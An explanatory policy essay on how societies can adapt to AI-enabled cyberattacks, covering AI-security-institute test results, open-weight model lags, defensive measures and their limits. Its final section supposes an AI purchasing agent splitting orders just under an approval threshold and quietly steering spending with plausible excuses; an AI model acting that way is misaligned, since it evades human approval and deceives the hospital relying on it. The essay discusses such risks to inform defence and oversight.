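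Spreading defences across society doesn't make them independent. Thousands of organisations had each chosen CrowdStrike's monitoring software, and one faulty update crashed their computers on the same day.

### The case for extraordinary action

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier work and agrees that economic data so far fit their view of AI as a normal technology. He then asks what happens if they are wrong. Some technologists expect AI systems to start building better AI systems, which would build better ones in turn. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which also changed the world but did not turn themselves into something more dangerous. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that there is a 60 per cent chance of AI systems building better successors by 2028.

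According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson also argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developers expecting them. Nobody can prepare a specific defence against an unpredicted ability, but a government can still hold back the model until someone has tested it, without knowing in advance what the test will find. Thompson writes that he can understand a plan for the state to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as implied support, and complain that he doesn't say what the rules would be.

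The best recent evidence for Thompson's point about surprise comes from AISI, which spent five months building a hardened test network called Zero Energy. In December 2026 it announced that two of OpenAI's models had broken in. The network "was solved the first time we used it", AISI said, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). (The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run.)

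The test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. Even so, the models did original security research that AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

Surprises like this one also support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. If nobody knows which ability will come next, a country should want defences such as segmented networks and tested backups, which work against many kinds of attack. It might also want time to build them.

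### Limits that buy time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025) that restrictions can at most gain time. She distinguishes two things a government might try to control. One is the *frontier*, the most capable models at any moment, which need huge clusters of chips that officials can count. The other is a *fixed capability*, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The first model with that capability may be enormously expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, often to the price of a good gaming computer within a couple of years.

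She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In the same way, controls on a fixed AI capability would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

An *adaptation buffer* is Toner's term for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models closed for longer, and researchers by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She wants governments to use the buffer for large projects, such as stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure operators rework their security.

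Bernardi and colleagues also want both restrictions and defences. They add that a society that has adapted can tolerate more open model releases, so defences reduce the need for restrictions as well as compensating when restrictions fail. Governments have long tried both to limit climate change and to adapt to it, and the paper cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate funding.

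An example shows why the two approaches support each other. If attackers will have an ability in 6 months and the defence against it takes 24 months to build, society is exposed for 18 months.

| Months until attackers have the ability | Months to build the defence | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

Delaying attackers by six months helps even if defenders don't speed up, but in the table's example it removes the exposure entirely only if they do. The table assumes one threat at a time. Toner is pessimistic about several new dangers arriving within a few years, because the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all of them at once.

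### How far behind open-weight models are

The adaptation buffer depends heavily on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for hacking skills at four to seven months. For most of 2025, it had been six to ten months.

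AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, it did about as well as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

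Other estimates fall in a similar range. Alexander Barry measured the newer GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI had put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks, so the measured lag depends a good deal on the test.

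Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to eight months would give attackers an open-weight equivalent between August and December. AISI warns that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such a large jump, and the first evidence is mixed. Mythos completed AISI's 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so for about 20.

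If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model could break into a network like Zero Energy between January and May 2027. That is an extrapolation from a few months of data.

Defenders could have less time than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests. Some attackers get past the safeguards on closed models and don't need to wait for open-weight ones. A better agent program can suddenly make an older model more dangerous. And when an open-weight model catches up, it may be far cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

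Restricting open-weight models would also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the AI-safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

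### What defenders can build in that time

Some defences fit easily into four to eight months, and others don't come close.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within 4 to 8 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a controller off the public internet | Hours or days | Yes, if the owner acts |
| Installing one urgent patch | Days or weeks | Usually |
| Bringing the new US rules on DNA screening into force | 29 months, from the order of May 2025 to October 2027 | No |
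| Cutting memory-safety flaws in Android from 76 to under 20 per cent of the total | About six years | No |

A country with only a few months should therefore start with the quick measures, which mostly restrict access and close old security holes. Britain's NCSC gave similar advice after the Zero Energy result. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it told organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor, and deal with flaws "within hours, not days". In 2024 it had allowed five days for the most exposed systems. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

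The NCSC's annual review also suggests that basic measures would prevent many attacks. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Passkeys, patches and fewer exposed services would block many of these.

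The same review counted 80 nationally significant attacks among 337 that needed the NCSC's help. Incident counts are a poor measure of whether a country is adapting, because they also depend on how many attackers try and how many victims report. More useful measures would be how many days hospitals take to patch their exposed servers, how many controllers a scan can find on the public internet, and how long a water company needs to restore its systems from backup in a drill. Officials could compare the patching and restoration times with the lag of open-weight models.

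### Who pays and who bears the loss

An organisation that neglects its security often bears only part of the damage. Suppose a hospital could pay $1 million a year to cut its annual risk of a serious attack from 10 to 5 per cent. An attack would cost the hospital $10 million and its patients and neighbouring hospitals another $30 million. The improvement would save the hospital only $500,000 a year on average, so the hospital would lose money by paying for it, even though the total saving for everyone affected would average $2 million a year.

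In February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. The remote-access system they used did not require a second proof of identity. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94 per cent reported financial damage from the attack, and none of them could have turned on the missing identity check. The attack also cost Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion, so a firm can underinvest in security even when its own potential losses are huge.

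Governments can shift losses to whoever is able to prevent them. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a case. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to delay suspicious payments. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of connected equipment and software to supply security updates for a set period. As adopted, its main duties apply from December 2027. It will do little for equipment on sale before then, such as the French supermarkets' refrigeration controllers.

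NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. Fines and liability rules work on a bank that has money to invest, but they do much less for a village waterworks that has none.

### Hospitals, schools and water utilities

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. Few of these small systems could employ a security specialist. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were breaking a federal law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some still used default passwords. In 2023 the agency had told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of waterworks, but several states and two industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction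 that October. The following month, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept running.

American schools want help with cybersecurity. When the Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million for it over three years, they applied for $3.7 billion. In the PaperCut campaign, nearly half of the installations that attackers broke into were in education.

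Hospitals also can't easily stop work to replace equipment. A scanner may depend on an old version of Windows that no longer gets updates, and replacing the scanner can cost more than a year's security budget. The hospital can put it on a separate part of the network, but someone has to design and maintain that separation.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-run attacks. TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as urgently as a live incident. It asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies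 to provide "significant funding", training and access to models.

The letter specifies no sums of money or deadlines, so nobody can check whether a signatory has done its share. Anthropic had been more specific in April, giving figures for the free model use and donations it offered through Project Glasswing. Free use of a model does little to help a waterworks that has nobody to run the model. Many of the signatories also sell AI or security products and would profit from the spending they recommend. The letter contains no request for any of them to delay a model.

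Kapoor and Narayanan admit that government is the weak point in their argument. Resilience needs legislators to allocate money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to act, and they write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at this. They blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. A restriction on models can look attractive simply because a president can impose it alone, on a few companies. They propose improving ordinary government instead, which they concede is hard, but they do not estimate how long it would take. This is a serious omission because the buffer is only four to eight months.

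### Defending against far more capable AI

Some people who expect AI to become much more capable than humans think that even well-funded defences would lose. In their view, the defender has to protect every machine while the attacker needs only one gap, and only the defender follows the law. An attacker can scan the whole internet and break into any vulnerable computer it finds, but a security researcher who finds the same computer can't patch it without the owner's permission.

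Governments can sometimes get that permission from a court. In April 2021 the FBI obtained an order to remove programs that intruders had hidden on hundreds of American email servers to keep their access, without asking the owners first. The owners still had to patch the flaw the intruders had used. A legal process that takes days will usually be too late if attacks take minutes.

A defender doesn't always have to protect everything. An attacker may need only one way in, but it must then complete the rest of the attack chain, and defences such as an approval step or a one-way gateway may stop it. The law also helps defenders, who can work together openly, buy computing power in bulk and call the police. These advantages are more useful against criminals than against an AI system that the threat of arrest doesn't deter.

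Toner does not claim that adaptation would work against such a system. People have long experience with the misuse of new tools, she writes, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She is more open to controls on advanced chips as a defence against this risk, because the most capable models still need large clusters that governments can find. So someone could agree with her about adapting to hackers and terrorists and still want strict limits on the most capable models.

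### Harms largely out of reach

*Persuasion* offers few places to put a check. A company can guard against fraud by controlling payments, but a political campaign needs only to change voters' minds, which they are entitled to do. Bernardi and colleagues list possible responses to AI-run election manipulation, including criminal penalties, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and held the election again five months later. Few democracies could do that often without losing public trust, and a rerun wouldn't help if a hundred million people had each received slightly different, mostly accurate arguments from an AI system they liked.

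*Concentration of power* is harder still, because security measures enforce the decisions of whoever owns the system. Passkeys and network monitoring protect a dictator's files as well as a hospital's. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, some of whom could refuse an order. If AI systems did their work, requiring two officials to approve an action would offer little protection when one person controlled the systems filling both roles. Courts, elections and competition law offer some protection against autocrats, whether or not they use AI, but security teams can't create these institutions. Restrictions on AI could make the problem worse if they left the most capable models to one government or a few companies.

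An AI that misuses access it was legitimately given gets past most of the defences because it doesn't need to break in. Suppose a hospital lets an agent buy supplies and requires a person to approve anything over $5,000. The agent could place 40 orders a day at $4,900 and spend $196,000 without asking anyone. A daily limit would stop that, but it wouldn't stop the agent from consistently choosing a slightly worse supplier and giving a plausible reason each time.

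Companies have the same trouble with dishonest employees. They limit it by dividing duties, checking samples of work and making people take holidays while a colleague does their job. All of these would help with an AI agent too, provided the substitute isn't another copy of the same model. But they require someone who can tell good work from bad, and a hospital that has relied on the agent for five years may have nobody left who knows what the supplies should cost. Its safety would then depend mostly on how the developer trained and tested the model. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their three examples of AI risk.
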